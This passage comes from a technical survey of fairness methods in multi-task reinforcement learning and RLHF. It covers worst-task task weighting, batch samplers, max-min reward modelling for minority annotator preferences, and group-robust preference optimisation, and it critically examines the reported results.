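To move weight to the weakest task, the developer needs a measure of how well the model is doing on each task. Supervised methods of this kind normally use the loss, but GRPO's loss can't distinguish total failure from total success. If a prompt's answers are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero, so the loss is zero. If the answers are mixed, the advantages add up to zero, so the loss is also zero until an update changes the model, whatever the success rate (unless the loss includes a separate penalty).

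Ramesh and colleagues therefore use each task's average reward, J_k. They start from the mean objective with a gap constraint, and relax it to a max-min problem in which each task has a weight z_k. The weights are proportional to e^(ξ_k), and after every step the scores ξ_k change as follows:

ξ_k ← ξ_k − β z_k (J_k − Σ_j z_j J_j)

A task whose reward is below the weighted average gains weight, and a task above it loses weight.

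In their three-puzzle run, this rule soon put nearly all the weight on the weakest task, then shifted it abruptly when another task became weakest. After the first few steps, the model trained on almost no Countdown problems. Average accuracy ended up low, and so did worst-task accuracy, which the rule was meant to maximize.

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) describe the same difficulty for simulated robots. They add that the agent collects too little data on the neglected tasks to estimate their returns well, so it may not detect when one of them needs more training.

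Corrado and colleagues limit how far the sampling probabilities can move from equal. Each task's probability is proportional to e^(η·gap), where the gap is the task's target return minus its current return. With gaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and η = 2, the weakest task gets 53% of the episodes instead of all of them, as it would without the limit. On standard sets of 10 and 50 robot tasks, they report faster learning and higher worst-task returns than with earlier sampling methods.

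Ramesh and colleagues tried a similar restraint, which pulls the scores ξ_k back towards zero and so keeps the weights closer to equal. They prefer to add a second signal, the improvement I_k, which measures how much the last update raised the task's GRPO objective. In the rule above, they replace J_k with

I_k + λJ_k

Suppose one task has a reward of 0.20 and an improvement of 0.05, while another has a reward of 0.40 and no improvement. Each task's total is its improvement plus λ times its reward, and if the weights start equal, the task with the lower total gains more weight. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 0.09 and 0.08, so the second task gains more weight even though its reward is twice as high. With λ = 1.2, the totals are 0.29 and 0.48, so the first task gains more.

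The improvement is also zero for tasks that the model always fails or always solves, so the reward term is still needed to tell them apart. Strictly, a small λ favours equal improvement across tasks, although Ramesh and colleagues describe it as favouring average performance. Equal improvement can mean holding back an easy task that would have raised the mean.

The evidence that the improvement signal works better than simply pulling the weights towards equality is mixed. With three puzzles, a strong pull gave similar worst-task accuracy to the improvement signal and a higher average, mostly because it did better on Countdown, while the improvement signal did better on ARC. With nine tasks, the same strong pull gave lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO. A weaker pull did better than DAPO but not as well as the improvement signal with a large λ.

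Neither method avoids the problem of a subgroup that no policy can help. A task that the model cannot learn has a low reward and no improvement, so both terms in Ramesh and colleagues' method give it more weight. Corrado and colleagues' gaps have a similar weakness if the target is out of reach, though the user can lower the targets for some tasks. In Ramesh and colleagues' main experiments the model could learn even the weakest task, so the results don't show how their method handles a task that the model can't learn.

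### Filling the batch in the right proportions

Increasing a task's weight isn't enough if most of its prompts give no gradient. When Ramesh and colleagues adjusted the weights without correcting for this, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the prompts that gave a gradient, so an ARC prompt was roughly a fifth as likely to give one as a prompt from the other two tasks. The model gave 72 answers per prompt, so 77% of prompts would give a gradient even if it solved each one only 2% of the time. It must therefore have solved many ARC prompts almost always or almost never.

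Their ratio-preserving sampler applies the weights to the useful prompts:

1. Draw the number of useful prompts that each task should supply, using the weights as probabilities.
2. Generate answers and discard the prompts that give no gradient.
3. Sample more prompts from the tasks that are still short, until every task has its number or the sampler has used up its allowed rounds.

To save rounds, the sampler draws extra prompts, up to five times as many, from tasks that have recently had many prompts discarded. This correction can require many extra prompts. With eight answers per prompt, getting 16 useful prompts takes about 16 prompts from a task with a 50% success rate and about 107 from a task with a 2% success rate.

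*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) corrects a related mismatch. Answers to some tasks take longer to generate and score, so faster tasks supply more than their intended share of finished answers. The paper's sampler doubles the weight of a task that has supplied only half its intended share. After 683,000 answers, the shares differed from their targets by 0.027 percentage points on average. The sampler also counts finished answers that give no gradient, so it doesn't solve the problem with ARC.

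Ramesh and colleagues tested the adjusted weights and the sampler separately on the three puzzles:

| Training | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Adjusted weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| Sampler only, equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

With both parts and λ = 0.25, worst-task accuracy was 58.8%, which is 28 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO.

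With equal weights, the sampler still trains on the mean objective, yet it produced 24 points of the 28-point gain. Moving weight to the weakest task added only about 4 more. The sampler also raised the average by 17 points, so GRPO neglected the weakest task mostly because it failed to learn it, not because neglecting it gave a higher average.

Those 4 points, and the 6-point lead over DAPO, are small enough for noise to matter. The test set had 200 problems per task. If each figure came from one pass through them, the difference between 58.8% and 52.6% would have a standard error of about 5 points. But a single pass would give multiples of 0.5%, and these percentages aren't, so they must be averages and the true error may be smaller. Ramesh and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the training. In a separate comparison by training time, they report GRPO's worst-task accuracy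 as 34.5% instead of 30.3% after 80 hours, which is how long GRPO takes to run 720 steps.

The time comparison favours their method more clearly. Extra sampling made each step take 10% longer than with DAPO, but with λ = 0.2 the method reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98.0 hours. At 80 hours, worst-task accuracy was 53.6% with their method and 43.2% with DAPO, and average accuracy was 60.6% and 59.4%, respectively.

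### Nine tasks and larger models

In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the same model on easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, with eight answers per prompt. As they raised λ from 0.1 to 1.2, worst-task accuracy rose and average accuracy fell. At λ = 1.2, worst-task accuracy reached 46.3% (on the hard Zebra puzzles), 16 points above GRPO's and 6 above DAPO's. With a small λ, accuracy was higher than DAPO's on the hard tasks and lower on the easy ones.

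In this run, helping the weakest task did worsen results elsewhere. The sampler had already removed much of the waste, so giving one task more places in the batch left fewer for the other eight. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the developer wants, as it did with Even and Drop.

The nine-task run also used a looser filter, which kept a prompt if its answers differed in any part of the reward, including format. If all eight answers are wrong and one is also badly formatted, the prompt passes the filter, but the model learns only about format from it. The sampler can therefore fill a hard task's places with prompts that don't help the model solve the task, at least until the model has learned the format.

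Training on one task after another could keep tasks from competing within a batch. Ramesh and colleagues tried this with 240 steps for each kind of puzzle, in two orders and with both GRPO and DAPO. The best of these runs had a worst-task accuracy of 41.1%, compared with 46.3% for joint training with their method. Accuracy on earlier puzzles fell once training moved to the next kind, and the results depended on the order.

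Two further experiments used models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B trained for 150 steps on a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions, and ARC was the weakest task:

| Training | Worst-task accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 15.0% |
| DAPO | 25.0% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 37.6% |

This 12.6-point lead over DAPO is twice as large as the lead in the puzzle experiments and came from a more varied set of tasks. As before, the larger λ gave a lower average.

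The other model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, trained on questions from four sciences. Its worst-task accuracy reached 45.8%, higher than with any other method. Ramesh and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint by worst-task accuracy, because several of the other methods improved and then declined. Choosing checkpoints this way tends to inflate every method's score.

All four experiments come from one team, and no model had more than 7 billion parameters. Ramesh and colleagues note that their method aims to protect only the tasks in the training mixture, so developers can't expect it to help with tasks they leave out. They also note that they tested it only with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

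The second limit matters because the weights depend on comparing rewards between tasks. If a strict judge scores essays and a program checks arithmetic, essays may look like the weakest task only because the judge gives low marks. *CARE-RL* (2026) trains on both open-ended and verifiable tasks. Its reward model selects either an overall judgement or a list of criteria for each prompt. The method trains on the domains in stages and weakens the parts of each update that conflict with earlier domains. Better scoring makes the reward for each task more reliable, but a developer would still have to put the rewards on a common scale before looking for the weakest task.

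### Grouping prompts by difficulty

A developer who lacks task labels, or who cares about weaknesses within a single task, can group prompts by difficulty. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematics prompts in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They track how often at least one of eight answers to each prompt has recently been right, and move the prompt to another bin when this rate changes enough. They also keep a running average of the loss in each bin and multiply the bin's advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with that average.

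This differs from Multi-Task GRPO in two ways. First, the weights depend on the GRPO loss (plus a penalty for moving away from the original model), which is the measure that Ramesh and colleagues reject. If the model fails every prompt in a bin, only the penalty remains, so the loss doesn't reflect the bin's difficulty. Second, Panaganti and colleagues apply the weights to the advantages, not to the number of prompts. When all the answers to a prompt are wrong, its advantages are zero whatever the weight. With the four answers per prompt used in training, only 8% of prompts with a 2% success rate would give a gradient.

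The method therefore mainly emphasizes prompts that the model sometimes solves. With a 4-billion-parameter model, most of the weight went to prompts of intermediate difficulty. Panaganti and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model learns most from such prompts. But the method may do little to improve performance on the hardest prompts.

The bins also make the worst-case objective harder to interpret. A prompt leaves the hardest bin once the model can solve it, whereas D remains the same district when its service improves. The success rate in the hardest bin is low by definition, so progress appears as fewer prompts in the bin. Low scores on one topic can also go unnoticed if its prompts are spread over several bins.

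In a small test on the MATH benchmark, the method raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%. A simpler version based on fixed classes reached 37.7%, but its weights narrowed to about 12 groups, while the full method kept about 24 active. This narrowing is a milder form of the collapse that Ramesh and colleagues saw.

The main experiments measured performance on whole benchmarks. Panaganti and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 13% in the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct. The 13% gain was for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose share rose from 56.3% to 63.7%, or 7.4 percentage points. These results come from each run's best checkpoint.

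A second method in the same paper varies the number of answers per prompt instead of the weights, keeping the average at four. Under a simplified model of gradient noise, the best number of answers is proportional to the square root of a bin's variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many. Extra answers also make mixed sets more likely. At a success rate of 2%, going from 4 answers to 16 raises the chance of a gradient from 8% to 28%. This method did about as well as reweighting. On the AIME competition problems, where all three model sizes scored lowest, the two methods scored 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO.

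### The lasting cost of neglect

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *FEAST* that a neglected task may not catch up as soon as its weight returns, so moving weight back and forth between tasks may do harm. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on three games, either with equal shares of the prompts or with one game's share cut to a thirteenth. They compared the two runs after the model had seen the same 256 prompts from that game, which took 24 updates with equal shares and 104 with the smaller share.

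The model with the small share trailed by 9.8 points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 18.4 on the code-breaking game Mastermind and 2.0 on Countdown. After 512 prompts, its success rate was zero on all three, while equal sampling had improved results on every game. Training on the other games between these prompts can undo earlier learning, so a task that temporarily loses its weight may need more data to reach the same level.

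Samplers that favour whatever the model currently learns from most easily can create this kind of neglect. Zhu and colleagues compared several on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table problems, with the same number of answers per update:

| Sampling | Logic | Average of nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.5% | 22.7% |
| Uniform | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| ADS | 1.5% | 28.5% |
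| BOTS | 4.6% | 33.3% |
| TAC | 22.1% | 35.0% |
| FEAST | 31.7% | 36.2% |

ADS, BOTS and TAC are earlier adaptive samplers. ADS favours clusters of prompts with higher success, and the model trained with it learned no logic.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, FEAST, finds clusters without task labels and gives every cluster a chance of being selected at each update. It reserves the same number of answers for each selected cluster. Within a cluster, it generates more answers for prompts whose first few answers receive different rewards. This protects the model's opportunity to learn each task but doesn't give the weakest task priority. When Zhu and colleagues allowed answers to be reallocated between clusters, the average fell by 3.8 points, though they tested this with only one seed.

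The scores in the table are averages over three seeds. Another sampler, DUMP, averaged 25.3% on logic, but its standard deviation between seeds was 14.7 points. A single run can therefore be very misleading about a method's performance on one task, which is another reason to be cautious about the smaller differences in *Multi-Task GRPO*.

With an 8-billion-parameter model and two seeds, uniform sampling raised the average from 41.2% to 50.7% but lowered the simulation score from 8.5% to 6.4%. FEAST raised both, to 51.7% and 10.9%. FEAST reserves training for every cluster, but this didn't ensure that every category benefited. On a separate set of science, mathematics and code problems, the smaller model's average was 3.3 points higher with FEAST than with uniform sampling, but the five categories that gained least were on average 2.5 points lower.

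## Reward models trained on majority and minority preferences

When each task has its own reward, a developer can see which task is behind. Human preferences often come without a separate reward for each subgroup. The developer has to learn a reward function from annotators' choices, and a single function for everyone averages over the subgroups before reinforcement learning starts.

### From choices to a reward

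Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described earlier for training on annotators' choices, starts from a trained language model called the reference model, which writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to each prompt x. To fit the reward model r to the choices between them, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking y₁ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

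P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

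### What pooled choices average

Suppose annotators who like detail make 80% of the comparisons and pick the more detailed answer 90% of the time. Annotators who like brevity make the other 20% and pick the more detailed answer 10% of the time. In the pooled data, the more detailed answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons.

If the reward model predicts that it wins with probability q, the average loss is

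−0.74 log q − 0.26 log(1 − q)

The slope of this loss is zero only at q = 0.74, so a well-fitted model predicts that value. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that the pooled loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal Σ η(u) p_u, where p_u gives the choice probabilities of subgroup u and η(u) is that subgroup's share of the data. The reward model therefore learns the population-weighted mean of the subgroups' choice probabilities.

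The 74% figure still reflects the minority's preference, but reinforcement learning can remove almost all of that preference's influence. The detailed answer's reward exceeds the brief answer's by log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. If the reference model writes both answers equally often and β = 1, the trained model gives the detailed answer 74% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the brief answer about once in 35,000 responses.

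Averaging users' choices also differs from averaging their benefits. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms low-income students badly.

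Suppose an answer that mentions the grant is worth 0.45 to the 80% of students with high incomes and 1 to the rest, while an answer without it is worth 0.50 to the high-income students and 0 to the rest. The mean value is 0.56 with the grant and 0.40 without, so maximizing the mean would protect the minority here. But if all students pick the answer that is worth more to them, 80% of choices go against the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, pooled learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of being chosen over another answer. Each student's choice therefore counts equally, however strong the preference behind it.

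Noise in people's choices partly corrects this, because people who hardly care choose almost at random. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models each user's choice probability as σ(b · difference in value), where a larger b means less noise. With b = 5, high-income students reject the grant answer only 56% of the time and low-income students almost never reject it, so the grant answer wins 55% of all comparisons.

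The correction is incomplete. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can have a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b))

At b = 5 this is 2.5, so for some populations any method loses about 60% of the achievable average. For RLHF, the distortion is at least roughly b when b is large, and it can grow exponentially with b when the policy must stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues describe the pooled reward as that of a "mythical user". Training on it can serve real users poorly even when judged by the average across them.

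*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long annotators take to choose, which gives information about how strong their preferences are. In a linear model, this recovers the population's average preference from anonymous choices. It would help the low-income students above, but not a minority that is neglected even when the average is estimated correctly.

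### What the "impossibility" result proves

Chakraborty and colleagues measure a subgroup's loss by its alignment gap. This is the difference between what the subgroup would get from a model trained only for it and what it gets from the pooled model, both scored by its own reward minus the KL penalty. Their theorem, which they call an impossibility result, gives a lower bound:

gap(u) ≥ λ/(64β²L) · ε(1 − η(u))/D²

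- η(u) is the subgroup's share of the data.
- ε measures how unusual its preferences are. It is the distance between u's choice probabilities and those of some other subgroup j, minus the largest distance between j and any third subgroup. With only two subgroups, it is the distance between them.
- β is the strength of the KL penalty, which holds all policies near the reference model and so narrows the gap.
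- D is the greatest length of the feature vectors from which the model computes rewards, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those vectors. It is near zero if the features hardly vary in some direction.
- L limits how fast log-probabilities can change as the policy changes. It is large if some answers are very improbable.

With two subgroups, the pooled choice probability is off by ε(1 − η(u)) for subgroup u, where ε is the difference between the two subgroups' choice probabilities and η(u) is subgroup u's share of the pool. The choice probabilities of people who prefer brevity and people who prefer detail differ by 0.8, so the error is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the minority (0.74 instead of 0.10) and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the majority (0.74 instead of 0.90).

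The last step of the proof squares D but not ε(1 − η(u)). Since this factor is at most 1, the guaranteed gap is smaller than stated in the theorem. For the minority in the example, the factor should be 0.41 instead of 0.64.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The bound is above zero, but it may be tiny, and it doesn't imply that the minority's preferences have no effect. It also depends weakly on the minority's size. As a subgroup shrinks from half the data to almost none, 1 − η(u) only doubles, or quadruples if the square is restored.

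The benchmark is also demanding, because it is a model made for one subgroup alone. If two subgroups have different ideal policies, no single policy can have a zero gap for both, whether it is pooled or max-min. The theorem therefore shows that people with different tastes can't all have their favourite model, but experiments are needed to determine whether the pooled model distributes the losses badly.

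### Reward-model accuracy as the minority shrinks

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews using the IMDb dataset. A simulated majority, with 80% of the preference data, chose the more positive of two reviews, and a minority with 20% chose the shorter one. After training on a single pooled reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. After max-min training, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

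The two preferences hardly conflict, since a review can be short and positive. Even the pooled data slightly favored shorter reviews. Between two equally positive reviews, the majority would split evenly and the minority would pick the shorter one, so the shorter one would win 60% of comparisons. The model probably lost this weak signal while fitting the reward or during reinforcement learning, but the test doesn't show which.

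The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. In one of them, the majority wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the minority wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted one reward model to mixtures of the two and tested how often it predicted each subgroup's choices. The last column below weights their results by the training mix:

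| Ratio | Majority | Minority | Unweighted average | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

When majority preferences outnumbered minority preferences 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, so training on its reward would tend to push answers away from what the minority prefers. Most of the drop in minority accuracy had already occurred at 2:1.

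Chakraborty and colleagues report the unweighted average as the total, and it falls clearly. A developer who tested on a held-out random part of the training data would instead see the weighted average, which at 10:1 is (10 × 0.716 + 0.420)/11 = 0.689. This is slightly better than in the balanced case, so the usual evaluation would hide the failure.

All the subgroup accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which is consistent with 250 test comparisons per subgroup. If that was the sample size, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.03. The minority's fall of 0.284 is far too large to be noise, but the majority's gain of 0.048 could easily be noise.

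### Clustering annotators and training for the minimum

To train for the worst-off subgroup, a developer needs a reward model for each one. Chakraborty and colleagues learn these without subgroup labels, using a form of expectation–maximisation:

1. Start with as many reward models as there are supposed to be subgroups.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
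3. Refit each model to the choices of its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.

They then apply the simplest form of the max-min loop, training at each step on the reward of the subgroup whose average reward is currently lowest.

Clustering requires several choices from each annotator. If annotators follow their subgroup's taste in 90% of comparisons, clustering on a single choice puts one annotator in ten in the wrong cluster, even when the reward models are perfect. With five choices each, fewer than one in a hundred are misplaced. Gölz and colleagues point out that users cannot be clustered when they are unlabelled and may give only one comparison.

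In the Tulu2-7B tests, the algorithm had placed every annotator in the right cluster after four rounds. The conditions were favourable, since the two subgroups were equally large and had opposite tastes, and the algorithm was set to find two groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models with the original Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won by the minority's criterion:

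| Training | PhD-level answers | Very informative answers | Unfriendly answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Max-min | 60.0 | 56.0 | 55.6 |

Max-min training scored 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than pooled training on the majority's criterion at the 10:1 ratio, so there was no sign that it made results worse for the majority.

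The comparison with pooled training on the 10:1 mix favours max-min training, because the max-min reward models seem to have come from the evenly mixed annotators. When pooled training uses the same balanced mix, max-min training leads on the minority's criterion in all three pairs, by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because the evaluation used only 50 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The tests also don't show what happens when the minority supplies few of the choices used to train its reward model.

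### A minority with few labels

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with different minority shares. As the share fell, max-min training produced reviews that scored worse with the minority. It needed a share of about 20%, the same as in the original experiment, to bring the two subgroups near parity.

Max-min training selects which subgroup's reward to optimize, but that reward may be wrong. The error in a subgroup's reward model is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons from that subgroup. If the minority supplies 100 comparisons out of 10,000, its error bound is ten times as wide as one based on the whole dataset. Increasing the minority's weight makes the policy follow a badly estimated reward more closely.

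Mukherjee and colleagues' repair is to learn common features from everyone's choices. If φ(x, y) is a vector describing a prompt and its answer, subgroup u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B w_u⟩

All subgroups share the matrix B, which contains K directions that stand for traits such as brevity or correctness. The vector w_u gives the weight subgroup u places on each trait, and the weights add up to 1. If φ has 768 entries and K is 2, a well-learned B reduces what the minority's comparisons have to determine from 768 numbers to one, the balance between the two traits.

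The error bound in the accompanying theory is too strong. For every subgroup, it depends on the size of the whole dataset, but only a subgroup's own choices can reveal its w_u. If the minority supplied no comparisons, the data would contain no information about its weights, yet the bound would be just as tight. The proof that sharing beats separate models relies on this bound, so the experiments are better evidence.

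Their first test again used film reviews. The majority now wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. In the second, a small model solved school mathematics problems. Both subgroups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted short solutions and the minority wanted Socratic ones, which proceed by guiding questions. The extended version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), lists the average minority scores to three decimals:

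| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training on the true scores reached 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Where sharing helped, it therefore closed less than half of the remaining gap in all but one case.

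For mathematics, separate models did better at 15% and 20%. This fits the usual pattern that a restriction helps when data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful. But the separate models also scored lower at 5% than at 1%, despite having more minority data. Results therefore probably vary between training runs by more than the reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004, so the exact percentage at which separate models start to do better means little.

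In both tests, the subgroups also shared a trait by design. If a minority wants the exact opposite of what the majority wants, B can still identify the dimension on which they disagree, but the opposition is harder to express because the weights must be positive and add up to 1.

### Comparing separately learned rewards

The dispatcher's returns are all shares of on-time answers, so they can be compared to find the lowest. Learned rewards have no such common unit. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding 3 to every reward of one subgroup doesn't change the choices the model predicts for that subgroup, but it can change the max-min policy.

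Suppose a model can write brief, medium or detailed answers, and the two subgroups' average rewards are as follows.

| Answers | Brevity subgroup | Detail subgroup | Minimum | Minimum after adding 3 to the brevity subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Detailed | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Max-min selects medium answers before the shift and detailed ones after it, although both sets of rewards fit the choices equally well. After the shift, the first subgroup's rewards are so high that its preferences no longer affect which answers max-min selects.

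Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that their linear formula solves it because it has no free constant. The formula makes the comparison well defined but not meaningful. Adding the same vector c to every φ(x, y) shifts subgroup u's rewards by ⟨c, B w_u⟩, which differs between subgroups, but leaves each subgroup's reward differences and predicted choices unchanged. Which subgroup counts as worst off therefore depends on the arbitrary origin of the feature vectors.

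A developer can remove the constant by measuring each subgroup's gain over the reference model. This makes the reference model the standard of fairness, so the comparison doesn't correct for how badly that model already served a subgroup.

The scale of the rewards is also hard to interpret. If one subgroup picks its favourite answer 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, the reward differences are 2.2 and 0.4. The second subgroup may have weaker preferences, or its members may have read the answers carelessly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models with a parameter for how closely annotators' choices follow their rewards. Choices alone can't separate this parameter from the size of the rewards, because the predictions depend only on the product of the two.

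Relative improvement, the bargaining rule from the flood example, avoids both problems because neither an added constant nor a change of scale affects the fraction it compares. However, it requires the developer to estimate the largest possible gain, which is hardest for the subgroup with the fewest labels.

### Worst-group loss without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the choices themselves. It treats β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest DPO loss among the subgroups, where each subgroup's loss is

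L_g = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))]

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The algorithm updates the subgroup weights as in the max-min loop, with high losses in place of low returns. (Its abbreviation is also GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the algorithm that standardises rewards within a rollout set.)

Comparing losses removes the problem of the additive constant, since each loss depends only on differences between rewards. But it introduces a bias towards noisy subgroups. If a subgroup's choices split 60 to 40 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of random guessing. A subgroup that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the 60–40 subgroup even after the model had learned everything it could about that subgroup's preferences.

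The method also puts the subgroup's name in the prompt, so a large enough model doesn't have to trade off one subgroup's preferences against another's. The same is true when users' prompts show what they prefer. The model only has to learn each subgroup's preferences equally well.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, using survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, the country with the highest loss did better than under ordinary training, and losses were more equal across countries. In a synthetic test, the method also did better than giving small subgroups more weight, particularly when the subgroups differed in their preferences as well as their size. The researchers note that the method offers little advantage when subgroups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

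The survey records what percentage of each country's respondents chose each option. For training, Ramesh and colleagues used the most popular option as the winner and a random other one as the loser. This protects each country's majority preference from being overridden by other countries, but it discards minority preferences within each country. The choice of subgroups therefore determines which disagreements remain in the training data.

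### Disagreement among real annotators

Some of the newest work still uses simulated annotators with clearly defined, opposed preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses three sets of 20 programmed raters who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers and follow their profile 80% to 85% of the time. Such tests isolate the effect of averaging but don't show how often real annotators form distinct subgroups.

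Real datasets often lack the necessary information. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, does not identify its annotators. In the PRISM dataset, only one participant rates each conversation, so nobody can measure disagreement about the same item. *Whose Gold?* therefore relies mainly on MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six language models. The crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual items, yet their overall rankings of the six models were identical. As with the reward model trained at 10:1, an aggregate result can look reassuring even when many individual judgements conflict.

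Even with several judgements per item, disagreement may be noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split may only mean that somebody misread the post. Such noise is a serious problem for clustering followed by max-min training, which could give the most careless annotators their own reward model and then train the policy to score well on it.

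A developer without annotator identities can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they mixed choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness, the model detected the difference without labels. Penalising answers with a wide spread of scores then made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers that pleased only the helpfulness raters. The same penalty could protect an unlabelled minority, though it would also discourage answers whose scores are merely uncertain.

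*PrefMoE* (2026) instead sends comparisons to several specialised parts of one reward model. On simulated control tasks, it barely outperformed a single network with 10 annotators but did so by much more with 100, although the number of comparisons stayed the same. Pooling therefore does more harm as annotators become more varied, even when there is no specific minority to identify.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the common reward should be abandoned because no way of combining people's preferences is neutral. Personalisation avoids the conflict between people's preferences when the system knows who is asking and the answer affects only that person. However, it needs even more data about each user than max-min training needs about each subgroup.

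Max-min training still produces one policy for everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diversity can fail if they reduce several acceptable answers to a single target. In the example with three lengths, max-min may always select medium answers, even though no subgroup prefers that length.

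## Floors and gap limits as constraints

Max-min training pursues the highest minimum it can reach, however far the mean falls. A designer who only wants acceptable service for every subgroup can instead state the level, a floor c, and maximise the mean among the policies that reach it:

max_π (J_1 + … + J_K)/K subject to J_g(π) ≥ c for every subgroup g

Researchers call a decision problem with requirements of this kind a constrained Markov decision process.

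A policy meets the floor exactly when its lowest subgroup return is at least c, so the highest floor that any policy can meet is the max-min value, 0.70 for the dispatcher. If the designer sets the floor there, the agent chooses the max-min policy with the highest mean return. It would then use the volunteer crew that can work only in A and B, which it has no reason to do under plain max-min.

### Multipliers

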